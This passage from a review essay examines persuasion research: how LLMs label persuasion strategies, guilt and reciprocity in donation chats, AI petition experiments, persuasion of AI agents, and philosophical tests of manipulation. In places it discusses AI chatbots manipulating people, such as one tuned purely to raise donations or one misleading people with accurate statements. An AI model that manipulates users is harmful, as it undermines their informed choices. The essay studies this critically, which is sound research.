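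All three models assigned the same strategy to only 34% of the 10,600 persuader turns. Pairs of models agreed more on broader questions, with a kappa of 0.38 to 0.54 for strategies, 0.44 to 0.62 for categories, and 0.66 to 0.75 for whether a turn was persuasion. An expert accepted 84 of the 100 labels they reviewed, but they could see each label while judging it, which makes agreement easier.

The categories turned out to be nearly useless for predicting who donated. Petrova and colleagues measured this with a pseudo R-squared:

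R² = 1 − ln L(categories) / ln L(baseline)

L is the probability that a statistical model assigns to the observed outcomes, and the baseline model gives every target the same chance of donating. The result is 0 if the categories add nothing and 1 if they predict every decision perfectly. It was about 0.015, so the categories explained roughly 1.5% of the variation. Given one random donor and one random non-donor, a model using the categories would identify the donor 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

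What a persuader writes may still make a difference. A typical conversation contained four or five strategies, and 72% of conversations had at least one from the category of norms, morality and values, so recording only whether a category was present is a very crude measure. Labelling errors also blur real differences. A broad category can also hide a strategy that works differently from the others. Guilt, for example, accounts for only 129 of the 1,331 turns in the norms category.

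When Petrova and colleagues tested 22 individual strategies, guilt stood out for its association with fewer donations. Of the 104 conversations in which Qwen3 found guilt, 32.7% ended in a donation, compared with 56.0% of the rest. In a typical example, the persuader asked, "Don't you want to help stop that?" after a remark about children dying of hunger. Reciprocity, such as an offer to match the target's gift, was associated with more donations. Targets donated in 72.2% of the conversations that contained it and 52.2% of those that didn't.

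The guilt result held for all three labellers, with gaps of about 23 or 24 points, even though they mostly flagged different conversations. Qwen3 flagged 104 conversations and the other two models about 35 each, but all three flagged only 16 of the same ones. The reciprocity result was less stable, with a gap of only 5.8 points when Mistral-Small did the labelling.

### Did guilt put people off, or did refusals bring it on?

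Conversations in which the persuader used guilt had 23 fewer donations per hundred, but guilt may not have caused the difference. Persuaders chose their strategies as they went along, and may have turned to guilt because the target was already refusing. This would be reverse causation, with the refusal prompting the guilt appeal.

An invented example shows how large a gap this could produce. Of 1,000 conversations, half are with willing targets, 80% of whom donate, and half are with reluctant ones, 30% of whom donate. Guilt has no effect on anyone, but persuaders use it on 5% of the willing targets and 20% of the reluctant ones. Guilt then appears in 125 conversations, 25 with willing targets and 100 with reluctant ones, and 50 of these people donate, or 40%. Among the other 875 people, 500 donate, or 57%, so guilt appears to lower the donation rate by 17 percentage points even though it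 has no effect.

The timing of the appeals fits this explanation. Targets donated in 45.9% of conversations where guilt first appeared early, 34.3% where it first appeared in the middle, and 15.6% where it first appeared late, by which time a persuader would know that things were going badly. Targets still donated less often after an early guilt appeal than when there was none, but only 37 conversations had an early appeal, so the difference could be chance.

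When Petrova and colleagues also adjusted for how positive and how interested the target sounded, guilt appeals were still associated with about 0.6 times the odds of donating. This doesn't settle whether guilt appeals reduce donations, because the adjustment used the target's average tone over the whole conversation, including replies to the guilt appeal. The averaged tone is therefore partly a cause of the appeal and partly a result of it. The labelling could also bias the estimate, because the models had access to the target's earlier replies, and a plain request may look more like guilt-tripping when it follows a refusal.

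Experiments avoid reverse causation by assigning the appeals at random, and the meta-analysis *When guilt works* found that guilt appeals have a small positive effect on average. Both findings could be right, because a charity's carefully designed advertisement may work better than a stranger's reproach in a chat window. Still, the experiments give good reason to doubt that guilt itself accounts for the whole 23 points.

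The same doubt applies to reciprocity. "I will match your donation" makes most sense once the target has shown some interest in donating, so the offer may often follow a decision to give. Wang and colleagues had already faced this problem in their smaller analysis of 252 targets. Of their ten strategies, only information about how to donate was significantly linked to donating, and they pointed out that people who already want to donate are more likely to ask how. They did not correct for testing ten strategies at once. If none of the ten had any effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would still be about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

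Even a target's "yes" in the transcript is an unreliable basis for comparing strategies. In the 300 conversations that Wang and colleagues' assistants labelled, 88 people agreed to donate and then gave nothing.

### Persuasion in nearly every AI reply

Poungpeth and colleagues looked for persuasive techniques in replies from five AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, that had not been instructed to persuade. They turned 40 popular posts from four Reddit forums, on politics, marketing, mental health and simple explanations of how things work, into short questions. A language model played users who asked these questions and responded in 15 different styles, such as venting or arguing. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled each reply from the five models with up to three of the 40 techniques.

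It found at least one technique in 7,654 of 7,657 AI replies and in 63.4% of 372 popular human comments on the same Reddit posts. The logical appeal was the most common technique in the AI replies, appearing in 68.9% of them and in 22.6% of the human comments. People relied more on negative emotions and the experiences of ordinary people.

But a scheme that marks nearly every reply may be counting ordinary explanation as persuasion. An example in the labelling instructions supports this suspicion. It is an answer about why nicotine patches and counselling help people stop smoking, and the instructions label the part on nicotine replacement a "logical appeal" because it explains the reasoning step by step. Any decent answer to a "why" question does that. If Maria asked how the charity spends its money, the chatbot's 85p figure would probably count as "evidence-based persuasion", even though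 she had asked for it.

In the donation conversations, persuaders were openly trying to get donations, yet Qwen3 classified 44% of their turns as greetings, acknowledgements and other conversation management. It seems unlikely that AI models answering questions about gluten and marketing tools were persuading people more often than fundraisers. The AI replies were probably longer than the fundraisers' turns, but the two schemes must also differ a good deal in what they count as persuasion.

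Length could also inflate the gap between AI replies and Reddit comments. If each sentence in both had a 20% chance of containing a technique, a four-sentence comment would contain at least one 59% of the time and a 15-sentence reply 96% of the time. Gemini also scored higher on the researchers' main accuracy measure for AI replies (98.1%) than for human comments (73.3%), which it labelled with a different setting. Even so, around four in ten of the labels it gave AI replies in the test matched neither human labeller's choices. Such errors affect the ranking of techniques more than the total number of replies found to contain one, since a reply needs only one correct label to count.

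The labels reflect some real differences between replies. Encouragement appeared in 53.1% of replies about mental health, compared with 19.6% overall. When the researchers told the models to be persuasive, framing became much more common, and questions that invite the user to reflect fell to just 3.7% of replies. An ordinary explanation can also change someone's mind. In *Just the Facts*, an AI told only to inform people reduced their conspiracy beliefs about as much as one told to persuade them.

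The audit is good evidence that AI replies contain a lot of material that could persuade someone, and that the kind of material varies by model and topic, but it is weak evidence that the models are trying to persuade anyone or that users change their minds as a result. Poungpeth and colleagues caution that a reply containing a technique isn't necessarily persuasive. Running the same labeller on recipes and encyclopaedia entries would be a useful check. If it found techniques in most of those too, the figure of 7,654 would mean very little.

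### Kellermann and Cole's objection

Even careful labellers may disagree because the categories overlap. In 1994 the communication researchers Kathy Kellermann and Tim Cole collected more than 800 strategies from published lists and reduced them to 64. They criticised the lists for not using one consistent feature to distinguish the strategies. For example, Marwell and Schmitt define a threat by its consequences and liking by the persuader's manner, so a threat made in a friendly voice could be both.

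PersuasionForGood has the same fault. It defines a personal story by its form, an emotional appeal by its effect on the listener, and foot-in-the-door by the order of the requests. A sad story about a hungry child that ends in a request for 10p could fit all three labels. This overlap is probably why the neural network confused stories with emotional appeals, and a better network would not remove it.

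The overlap is even clearer in the Influence Codebook, where the examples for three tactics show a speaker citing long experience in the field as a reason to accept a proposal. "Using one's expertise" is in the cognitive theme, "referent power" is in the relational and emotional theme, and "trust building through expertise" is in the cognitive-emotional theme. Kazemitabar and colleagues counted 299 uses of cognitive-emotional tactics and 245 of cognitive ones, and concluded that people under pressure tend to blend reason with feeling. Because the tactics overlap and there is no measure of agreement between labellers, another labeller might have counted more cognitive tactics than cognitive-emotional ones.

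Newer schemes deal with part of the problem. Petrova and colleagues merged labels, wrote decision rules and grouped strategies into categories, so researchers can fall back on the categories, where agreement is better. But they kept both "rational appeal" and "logical appeal", and Qwen3 used the first 928 times and the second 45 times. Most lists are also tied to one setting, so Muir, Dewdney and colleagues (2025), in *Social Influence across conversational contexts*, kept only techniques that earlier research had found in several kinds of conversation. They grouped these techniques under broader strategies and tested the strategies on transcripts ranging from negotiations to online grooming.

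Grouping labels doesn't supply the missing principle, though. Muir and colleagues' top-level strategies include "appeals to emotion", which describes what the speaker tries to change in the listener, and "negotiating", which describes an activity. The two can overlap, as when someone negotiates by making the other person feel guilty.

In 1994, O'Keefe suggested describing the features of messages instead of sorting them into strategies. A labeller would answer several questions about each line. Suppose a doctor writes to Maria, "I treat these children, so I'm asking you to give £2." The line's immediate aim is to get Maria to act, it draws on the doctor's standing, and its form is a direct request. None of these answers rules out the others, and researchers could calculate a kappa for each question.

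Whether a line is meant to change a belief or an action would be one of those questions. It might be among the hardest to agree on, because the answer can depend on where the line comes in the conversation. Labellers would need to see the surrounding turns and have a rule for lines meant to do both.

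## Whether changing a belief also changes what people do

Labelling the 85p figure as an appeal to belief doesn't show whether it will get Maria to give £2. Whately thought conviction was an essential part of getting people to act. Psychologists have since measured how often people act on what they believe, and how much their behaviour changes when someone changes their beliefs, attitudes or intentions.

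### How closely behaviour follows belief

The link between belief and behaviour is weaker than most people assume. Granados Samayoa and Albarracín (2025), in *Understanding Belief-Behavior Correspondence*, cite a synthesis of earlier meta-analyses that put the average correlation between a belief and a behaviour at 0.11 for health, 0.07 for the environment and 0.17 across all behaviours. If half of a group held a belief and half performed a behaviour, a correlation of 0.17 would mean that roughly 58% of the believers performed it, compared with 42% of the others.

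Many of the people who stormed the US Capitol in January 2021 believed that a "deep state" had conspired against Donald Trump, but many more Americans believed this and stayed at home. Circumstances often affect behavior more than beliefs do. For example, whether people follow health advice depends mainly on whether they can get to health services. Researchers who study one striking belief may also overlook a more ordinary belief that explains the behavior. Someone who thinks that vaccines are a tool for controlling the population may have skipped a vaccine appointment because injections hurt.

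But a small correlation doesn't show that a belief is unimportant. Suppose 1,000 people finish Maria's survey, 500 of them trust the charity, and ten give money, all of whom trust it. The correlation between trust and giving is only 0.10, because 490 people trust the charity and give nothing. The low average correlations are therefore better evidence that a belief is seldom enough to make people act than that people can act without it.

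### From a belief to an act

Granados Samayoa and Albarracín propose that a belief affects behaviour when the person works out what it implies for something they could do. They call this reasoning a *belief-to-behaviour inference*. In one of their examples, someone goes from "vaccines save lives" to "vaccines are good" to "I will vaccinate". But a person can accept the first belief without taking the later steps.

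They distinguish three types of belief, which differ in how much reasoning separates them from an act:

| Type of belief | What it claims | In Maria's case |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Something exists | There is a charity that pays for school breakfasts |
| Descriptive | Something has a certain quality | The charity is efficient |
| Outcome | Something leads to a result | If I give £2, a child will get breakfast |

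Granados Samayoa and Albarracín expect outcome beliefs to affect behaviour most because the chain of inferences from them to an act is the shortest. They also expect people to complete the chain more often when they are deciding what to do than when they are only gathering information. Distraction should disrupt a long chain more than a short one. On this account, the 85p figure is a poor choice for a tired person at the end of a survey, because she still has to work out how the charity's efficiency bears on whether to give her £2. A regular donor can skip this reasoning, since people who repeat an inference often enough come to make it automatically.

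The theory builds on a formula that the psychologist Robert Wyer used to describe how one belief affects another. Let A be the claim that most of the money reaches children, and C the conclusion "I will give":

P(C) = P(A) × P(C | A) + P(not A) × P(C | not A)

In the earlier example, the 85p figure raised Maria's probability for A from 0.4 to 0.67. Suppose she would give with probability 0.3 if she were sure A is true, and 0.05 if she were sure it is false. Her chance of giving then rises from 0.15 to about 0.22. Her belief rises by 27 points and her chance of giving by about seven, because the formula multiplies the change in belief by the difference between 0.3 and 0.05. If she is saving the money for her sister whatever the charity does with its funds, that difference is zero.

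Wyer and Goldberg tested the formula in 1970. It closely predicted whether people thought the government should control drug companies' profits, based on how likely they thought it was that the companies overcharged. Jaccard and King later applied it to people's expectations about their own smoking. In both studies people rated statements on paper, and neither study observed their behaviour. The predictions about goals, distraction and the length of the chain are mostly new, and Granados Samayoa and Albarracín describe experiments that would test them.

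### What a changed intention is worth

Intentions predict behaviour much better than beliefs do. McDermott (2016) reports an average correlation of 0.53 between intention and behaviour, which means that intention accounts for 28% of the variation in behaviour. But people who intend to exercise, for example, may also have more free time and fitter friends, so the correlation could overstate the effect of the intention itself.

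*Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (2006), by Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran, pooled 47 experiments that randomly assigned some people to a treatment that strengthened their intentions. On average, intentions rose by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.36. The typical treated person therefore had a stronger intention than about 75% of the comparison group, but did more of the intended behaviour than only about 64%.

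*The Intention-Behavior Gap*, a review of this research, warns that a correlation doesn't show how much behaviour would change if someone changed the intention. Here, though, the correlation happens to predict the change well. If a rise of one standard deviation in intention caused a rise of 0.53 in behaviour, a rise of 0.66 in intention would raise behaviour by 0.66 × 0.53 ≈ 0.35, almost exactly what the experiments found. The experiments may slightly overstate the effect of intentions, because a treatment that strengthens an intention can also remind people to act or make the act easier. Exercise seems to be harder to change. In a 2012 review of exercise experiments, Ryan Rhodes and Lauren Dickau found that a rise of 0.45 in intention came with a rise of only 0.15 in behaviour.

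Changing an attitude can also change behaviour. The 2016 version of *The impact of changing attitudes, norms, and self-efficacy on health-related intentions*, by Sheeran, Maki and colleagues, covered 204 experimental tests. Treatments that improved attitudes raised intentions by 0.48 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.38. So persuading people to think better of a healthy act can be expected, on average, to lead more of them to do it, though many still will not.

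### Matching the message to the outcome

If beliefs, attitudes and behaviour can change separately, a persuader might do best with a message designed for the one they want to change. Albarracín and Zhou, in *Matching the Intervention to Its Intended Outcome*, suggest using information about what is true to change beliefs, and evaluations or feelings to change attitudes. To change behaviour, they suggest recommending the act, showing that other people do it, and giving people practice. For example, "Condoms are safe" addresses a belief, while "This is how you use a condom" addresses behaviour. In research they cite, 95% of health messages didn't recommend any act.

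Practice is one of the best-supported ways to change what people do. In reviews of HIV-prevention programmes, those that trained people to manage risky situations, such as making decisions while drunk, increased condom use more than those that relied on verbal arguments. In a less direct test, agencies in 42 US counties were given both messages about behaviour and ordinary ones, and chose those about behaviour six times as often. The agencies' preferences may differ from what works on the public.

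A well-matched message can also backfire if it clashes with what a person already thinks or does. In one experiment, people read advice either to abstain from a drink containing a supposed alcohol substitute or to drink it in moderation. An accomplice of the researchers then got some of them to drink it. Among those who drank it, the people advised to abstain were keener to drink it again than the people advised to drink in moderation. They may have concluded that if they drank it despite a warning, they must really like it.

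Albarracín and Zhou therefore recommend an indirect approach for people whose habits conflict with the behavior being encouraged. For example, a chatbot could mention to Maria that some donors find it useful to pick a date and let her make her own plan, rather than telling her to give on Friday. But much of their case depends on comparing separate studies, and they acknowledge that many of their predictions are untested. Ideally, an experiment would compare several kinds of strategy and measure both attitudes and actions for each.

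### Real petitions, real signatures

The petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues did this on a large scale. They ran the first in September 2025 with 8,000 participants and the second in March 2026 with 9,950. Some people took part in both, so the total was 14,779 UK adults. Both experiments included GPT-4.1 and Grok 4, and the second also included Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Each person discussed one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear weapons, the treatment of pigs and child poverty. Conversations lasted about seven minutes. People rated their support for the petition and its sponsor on seven-point scales before and after the conversation, and then had the chance to sign. The control group talked to an AI about a subject such as fluoride or recycling.

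| Act | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Signing the petition | +12.8 points | +19.7 points |
| Directing charity money to the petition's sponsor | +11.3 points | +6.1 points |
| Donating from their own bonus | +4.9% of the bonus (about 8p) | Not measured |
| Clicking a button to raise money, up to 100 times | +2.3 clicks | Not measured |

The effects look smaller for acts that require more money or effort. Signing was free, though it meant agreeing to receive updates, and participants didn't have to use their own money to fund the sponsor. When they had to give up part of their bonus, the conversation added only about 8p on average. The clicking task was the only one that took real effort, and its result is no longer statistically significant if the child poverty petition is left out. The four measures use different units, so this pattern is only rough, but it is a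 reason to be cautious when predicting how AI could affect votes or diets.

The setting also helped the persuaders. Participants earned about £12 an hour and had to talk to the AI, whereas people who come across a campaign's chatbot online can close the window. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that getting people to engage at all may be a bigger obstacle to mass persuasion than finding the right technique.

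In the second experiment, all eight sets of instructions increased signing. The combined strategy, in which the model could choose among the other seven, increased it most, by 23.7 points, followed by if-then plans (21.2) and a series of increasingly specific commitments (20.6). Facts about the issue increased it least, by 16.2 points. The other four fell in between: stirring emotions, predicting regret, telling people they are the sort who act on their values, and giving evidence that one person's action makes a difference.

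Each strategy had about 1,000 participants, so chance alone could produce a gap of up to about four points between two equally effective strategies. The combined strategy's lead over facts is larger than that, but its lead over if-then plans is not, so a fundraiser could reasonably use either the combined strategy or if-then plans.

### How much two correlations can show

Hackenburg and colleagues conclude more broadly that attitude change and behaviour change are uncorrelated. They compared each condition's effect on support for the petition with its effect on signing. The correlation was 0.05 across the 15 conditions in the first experiment (five models, each with three types of instructions) and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second.

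These correlations look more precise than they are. Thousands of people took part, but the correlations compare conditions, so the sample sizes are 15 and eight. A standard method for finding the range of plausible values, devised by the statistician Ronald Fisher, first converts the correlation r to a quantity z whose error is easier to calculate:

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)], with standard error 1 / √(n − 3)

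| Step | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation r and number of conditions n | 0.05, n = 15 | 0.18, n = 8 |
| z | 0.050 | 0.182 |
| Standard error | 1/√12 = 0.289 | 1/√5 = 0.447 |
| z ± 1.96 standard errors | −0.516 to 0.616 | −0.695 to 1.059 |
| Converted back to a correlation | −0.47 to 0.55 | −0.60 to 0.79 |

Both ranges include zero, but they also include correlations large enough to be useful to campaigners. The ranges are approximate because the calculation treats the conditions as independent, although several share a model or a set of instructions. Random error in each condition's results also pulls correlations towards zero, which makes a real relationship harder to detect. In the first experiment, each condition had only about 430 people, so chance could move its signing rate by nearly five percentage points in either direction. The lack of a clear correlation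 is therefore weak evidence that no correlation exists.

The correlations also don't show whether a person whose attitude improves is more likely to sign. Every persuasive conversation began from the same instruction to get a signature. If that instruction produced most of the signatures, signing rates would be similar across conditions, whatever their effects on attitudes. The rates were fairly similar, with all eight strategies within 7.5 points of each other.

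### Facts, learning and people who already agreed

The comparison between facts and other strategies is stronger evidence, because it uses the responses of thousands of people instead of a handful of averages. In the first experiment, instructions to give facts about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for instructions drawn at random from a pool of 200. But they raised signing by almost the same amount, 12 and 13 points respectively. In the second experiment, facts were again among the best strategies for changing attitudes, but they raised signing by 16 points, compared with an average of 20 for the other strategies. The four-point gap has a margin of error of about three points, so it is probably real but could be small.

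Facts did get people to act, and 16 points is a large effect, but the additional change in attitudes didn't bring additional signatures. The attitude result agrees with the 2025 *Science* study, which also found that facts were the most persuasive strategy but didn't measure action.

Reported learning fits the same pattern. Across conditions in the first experiment, it had a correlation of 0.87 with attitude change but −0.15 with signing. Fisher's method gives ranges of 0.65 to 0.96 for attitudes and −0.62 to 0.39 for signing, which don't overlap. The second experiment found similar correlations, 0.85 and −0.16, but their ranges overlap because it had only eight conditions. People also rated their learning after the conversation, so someone who had just changed their mind may have concluded that they must have learned something.

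The conversations changed attitudes mainly among people who hadn't supported the petition beforehand, and increased signing mainly among people who had. Hackenburg and colleagues compare this to political campaigners' distinction between persuading opponents and mobilising supporters. The analysis was exploratory, but a check suggested that the pattern didn't arise merely because supporters had no room to move up the attitude scale.

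A simple threshold could produce this result even if attitudes matter a great deal. Suppose people sign only if their support is at least six out of seven. Facts might move a sceptic from two to four, a large change that produces no signature. Somebody who starts at six may need only a suggestion to sign now, with no change in their rating. Attitudes then determine who signs, but the people whose attitudes change most are not the people who start signing. The sceptic might also sign after a second conversation, which an experiment with one conversation can't detect.

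The petition results suggest that once Maria had accepted the chatbot's explanation of the office costs, helping her choose a date was a better next step than giving her another fact.

### Do the best messages for attitudes also get the most action?

O'Keefe's research seems to contradict all this. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* (O'Keefe, 2021) compared how the same pairs of messages did on different outcomes, using 317 studies of 22 ways to vary a message. The messages' relative effectiveness was "strikingly similar" for attitudes, intentions and behaviour, and intentions were an especially good guide to behaviour. In 2013, O'Keefe had also found that the average differences between message types were equivalent across outcomes. If these findings are right, a charity can choose between two leaflets by asking people what they intend to do, which is much cheaper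 than waiting to count donations.

Hackenburg and colleagues cite O'Keefe's 2021 study among works showing that effects on attitudes and behaviour don't always correspond, but the study's main finding supports a correspondence between them.

The two bodies of work agree more than this suggests. In O'Keefe's reviews, the differences between message types were usually small, with correlations of around 0.10. In the petition experiments, the best strategy for getting people to sign beat the worst by 7.5 percentage points. If about half the participants signed, that is equivalent to a correlation of roughly 0.08, which is close to the usual difference in O'Keefe's reviews.

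Hackenburg and colleagues argue that the choice of strategy matters considerably more for attitudes than for signing, with effects on petition support ranging over "an order of magnitude", from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations. But the ratio is large mainly because the lowest figure is close to zero. The gap of 0.23 standard deviations equals a correlation of about 0.11, which is also ordinary in size. The choice of strategy seems to have mattered slightly more for attitudes than for signing, and not much for either.

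Persuasion can also have large effects when messages differ little in how well they work. If two leaflets each double donations, the difference between their effects is zero. All eight petition strategies worked well compared with a conversation about fluoride, and a fundraiser might gain more from sending any of them than from spending a month choosing between them.

Researchers still disagree about whether a test of attitudes can identify the best strategy for action. O'Keefe's evidence covers far more studies and subjects than that of Hackenburg and colleagues. But research on message types mostly compares ways of arguing for something, such as stressing gains instead of losses, or telling a story instead of giving statistics. A better argument should improve both people's opinion of an act and their willingness to do it. An if-then plan contains no argument, so there is little reason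 to expect it to improve anyone's opinion of a petition. O'Keefe is probably right that attitudes can be used to choose between two arguments, but Hackenburg and colleagues are right to warn against using them to choose between an argument and a plan.

Intentions might do better in that comparison, since a plan to sign on Friday is itself an intention. The petition experiments didn't include intentions among their main outcomes, so they can't test O'Keefe's more specific advice.

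### Two months after talking to a whale

A chatbot that gets a signature right after a conversation may not affect what the person does a month later. *Whale You Go Green?* followed people for longer. The researchers randomly assigned 576 Americans to talk to one of four speaking avatars, to use a text chatbot, or to have no conversation. The avatars were a beluga whale, an ordinary woman, and imitations of the activist Greta Thunberg and the actor Emma Watson. All five had the same facts about packaging.

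Before and after the conversations, people chose one product from each of four pairs. In each pair, one product had less packaging. People who talked to an avatar chose on average 0.4 to 0.6 more low-packaging products than people who had no conversation. The text chatbot had the same facts but made no difference, so the facts alone can't explain the avatars' effect.

Changes in what people thought were less consistent. After the researchers corrected for multiple tests, only the whale avatar clearly improved attitudes towards the environment. No conversation had a detectable effect on climate denial, support for climate policies, or willingness to donate or share information. The Thunberg avatar's estimated effect on attitudes was also positive, and it was significant before the correction, so the results are not good evidence that the other avatars changed choices without changing minds.

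About two months later, 287 people returned. Those who had talked to the whale still chose about 0.66 more low-packaging products than the group with no conversation. Their attitudes were also higher, by 0.29 on a seven-point scale, but the margin of error included zero. The lasting difference in choices is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the effect of one conversation lasted two months, because participants could talk to their avatar again in a session in between. Direct comparisons also did not establish that the whale did better than the other avatars.

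The choices were simulated, and nobody paid for or received anything. The two products in each pair also had the same price, so choosing the greener one cost nothing extra. Even people who had no conversation chose an average of 0.57 more low-packaging products the second time, perhaps because they had worked out what the study was about. People's intentions after the first conversation predicted the habits they reported two months later, such as using less water and eating less meat. But both the intentions and the habits were self-reported, and people who want to seem green can exaggerate them.

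### When the target is an AI agent

AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks such as searching the web or writing code, can also be targets of persuasion. If Maria asked an agent to pick a charity for her £2, every charity's website would be an attempt to persuade it. As with people, it matters whether the agent's actions change along with its statements.

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) recorded models' views, then had the models debate another model, face its attempts at persuasion, or read and research a subject. They tested behaviour with tasks in which each option implied a view, much as choosing a vegan restaurant suggests support for veganism. After persuasion, GPT-5 changed its stated view in 72.7% of cases but its behaviour in only 43.3%. Claude Sonnet 4 changed its behaviour more often (37.8%) than its stated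 view (27.2%). Stated views tended to change early in a conversation, while changes in behaviour kept building up.

Changing an opinion unrelated to the task is a harder test of whether beliefs affect actions. Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) argued agents out of a position on a subject such as online privacy, then gave them unrelated work. Agents that had heard the arguments spent 56% longer on web research and visited 16% more websites than agents that had had a neutral conversation of the same length. They also finished coding tasks faster.

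The arguments probably didn't cause these changes by altering the agents' views. Web activity rose whether or not the agent had changed its position, and the combinations of personality and tactic that produced the most lasting changes of position didn't reliably produce the largest changes in behaviour. On most measures, the agents that heard arguments also behaved more like agents that had no earlier conversation than like agents that had a neutral one, so the neutral conversation may have been what changed how agents worked.

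Stated positions are also an unstable starting point. The main model in these tests, GPT-4.1 nano, changed its position and kept the new one in about half of the trials that used no persuasive tactic, and Llama 3.1 8B, another small model, did so in 87%. When Jeong and colleagues assigned the agent a belief immediately before the task, without persuasion, its behaviour did change. Agents made 3.2 searches on average when told that they believed a claim and 4.4 when told that they disbelieved it, though the research instructions were the same.

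## Separating manipulation from other persuasion in AI systems

If Maria gives her £2, we can't tell from the donation alone whether the chatbot treated her fairly. It might have answered her question about office costs, or it might have made her ashamed to close the page. Most people would say that only shaming her was manipulation. Philosophers disagree about what makes it manipulation, and anyone who wants to measure manipulation by AI has to pick a definition first.

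### Four tests for manipulation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) begins with an example in which Irving has failed to change Tonya's plans by giving her reasons. He might now charm her, exaggerate the advantages of his own plan, make her feel guilty, or put her in a mood that makes his plan look better than it is. A definition of manipulation should explain what these tactics have in common.

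One answer is that manipulative appeals bypass or weaken the target's reasoning. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, uses a definition of this kind and contrasts manipulation with rational persuasion, which leaves the target free to reflect on the reasons given. But plenty of innocent influence bypasses reasoning too. The question "Now or on payday?", for example, gives Maria nothing to reason about. Exaggeration can also manipulate her through her reasoning, by leading her to draw a sensible conclusion from a false premise. The study covers this case by counting misrepresentation as another way of bypassing informed reasoning.

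A second answer is that manipulation is hidden. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2018), in *Online Manipulation*, define it as "the covert subversion of another person's decision-making power". This definition fits a chatbot with secret instructions. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, objects that manipulation is sometimes overt. For example, if a friend sulks to get Maria to come to a party, she may go even though she knows what the friend is doing.

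According to the philosopher Robert Noggle, a manipulator tries to give someone beliefs that don't fit the evidence or emotions that don't fit the situation. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, calls this the most significant recent account. It explains why some emotional appeals are fair. If a school's breakfast money will run out on Friday, Maria's worry when she hears this is appropriate. The account depends on what the influencer is trying to do, so someone who sincerely passes on a false alarm isn't a manipulator. This makes it awkward to apply to a chatbot, which may have no view about what Maria ought to feel.

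Klenk's own test avoids this difficulty. On his view, manipulators are indifferent to whether their method reveals reasons to the target, and choose it for some other purpose. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk explains that he used to call this "carelessness", but the word suggested lazy manipulators, when many are careful schemers. His example is someone who shares fake news to show which group they belong to. They needn't want anyone to believe a falsehood, but they aren't trying to inform anyone either. *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* applies the idea to influence that is not accidental even if nobody intended it, including influence by generative AI.

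The indifference test suits a chatbot that a company has trained purely to raise donations, but it has the odd consequence that telling someone a true and relevant fact can be manipulation. If the chatbot learned in training to quote the 85p figure because it brings in money, then on Klenk's view it would be manipulating Maria, although an honest accountant might have told her the same thing in the same words. A transcript wouldn't show the difference, so somebody would have to examine the chatbot's training and instructions.

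The most practical way to judge a single message is to ask whether it would leave a reasonable person with beliefs and feelings that fit the facts. This is a version of Noggle's question that leaves out intention. Klenk's test is more useful for judging a whole system.

The tests also don't establish how much harm manipulation does. Susser and colleagues argue that it undermines people's autonomy. *Autonomy and online manipulation* replies that someone can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, so experiments are needed to find out whether manipulative technology reduces autonomy.

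### Fair and unfair versions of both kinds of appeal

Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, describes manipulation as a way of getting people to do things they were not at first inclined to do. This could suggest that the danger lies in action-changing appeals, and that appeals to belief are the respectable kind. But both kinds have fair and unfair versions:

| | Fair | Manipulative |
|---|---|---|
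| Belief-changing | Gives the 85p figure and explains what it includes | Gives the figure from the charity's one good year as if it were typical |
| Action-changing | Asks which day after payday would suit her | Tells her that only a heartless person would close the page |

The manipulative claim about spending is true, and the AI that promoted conspiracy theories also misled people with accurate statements. Marking a line as belief-changing therefore doesn't settle whether it is manipulative, and a labeller needs to judge that separately.

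### How 164 people sorted the techniques

Muir and colleagues studied persuasion by asking the people it is aimed at. They screened 2,129 research records, took techniques from 34 articles, and grouped 42 of them under seven strategies: rapport and liking, negotiating, appeals to emotion, appeals to logic, appeals to authority, social proof, and pressure. They dropped two techniques, conceding an argument and withdrawing a claim, because people in a pilot study didn't understand them.

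The main study had 164 British participants. Each imagined someone trying to get them to do something they were reluctant to do, and rated the other 40 techniques on a scale from 1 (persuasion) through 4 (manipulation) to 7 (coercion). They also rated how harmful each technique was, how likely it was to work, how much choice it left them, and how hidden the speaker's intentions were.

A statistical analysis sorted the ratings into two groups, one for persuasion and one that mixed manipulation with coercion.

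| Mostly persuasive (18 techniques) | On both sides (10) | Mostly manipulative or coercive (12) |
|---|---|---|
| Logical reasons, evidence, humour, friendliness, flattery, empathy, mentioning scarcity, and others | Making a request, making a claim, exchanging favours, promising rewards, making an emotional plea, citing social norms, citing a group's opinions, playing down the request, telling people they are being altruistic, treating them as if they already behave in the desired way | Guilt, peer pressure, anger, persistence, making people feel indebted, reminding them of commitments, threats, and others |

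Ratings of even a plain request were split, with 79 in the persuasive group and 72 in the other. The imagined scenario probably explains this. The speaker might have wanted money, free work, or help stealing from the participant's employer, and a request to steal is hard to rate as harmless. The ratings therefore reflect what people thought the speaker wanted as well as the technique.

The results raise a problem for the view that manipulation is hidden influence. People rated friendliness, humour and personal disclosure as the techniques that hid the speaker's intentions most, and threats and force as the most obvious. If hiding intentions were what made a technique manipulative, jokes would be more manipulative than guilt trips. A defender of the view could answer that hidden influence is manipulative only if it also subverts someone's decision, which most jokes don't do. Muir and colleagues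 take the result as a warning that harmless-looking techniques can lower people's guard before a harmful request, as in a romance scam.

The scale is based on the assumption that manipulation lies halfway between persuasion and coercion. *The Rise of Digital Manipulation* disputes this, because a lot of influence falls between the two without being manipulative. The scale gave participants no way to rate that influence separately from manipulation.

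### Google DeepMind's experiments with 10,101 people

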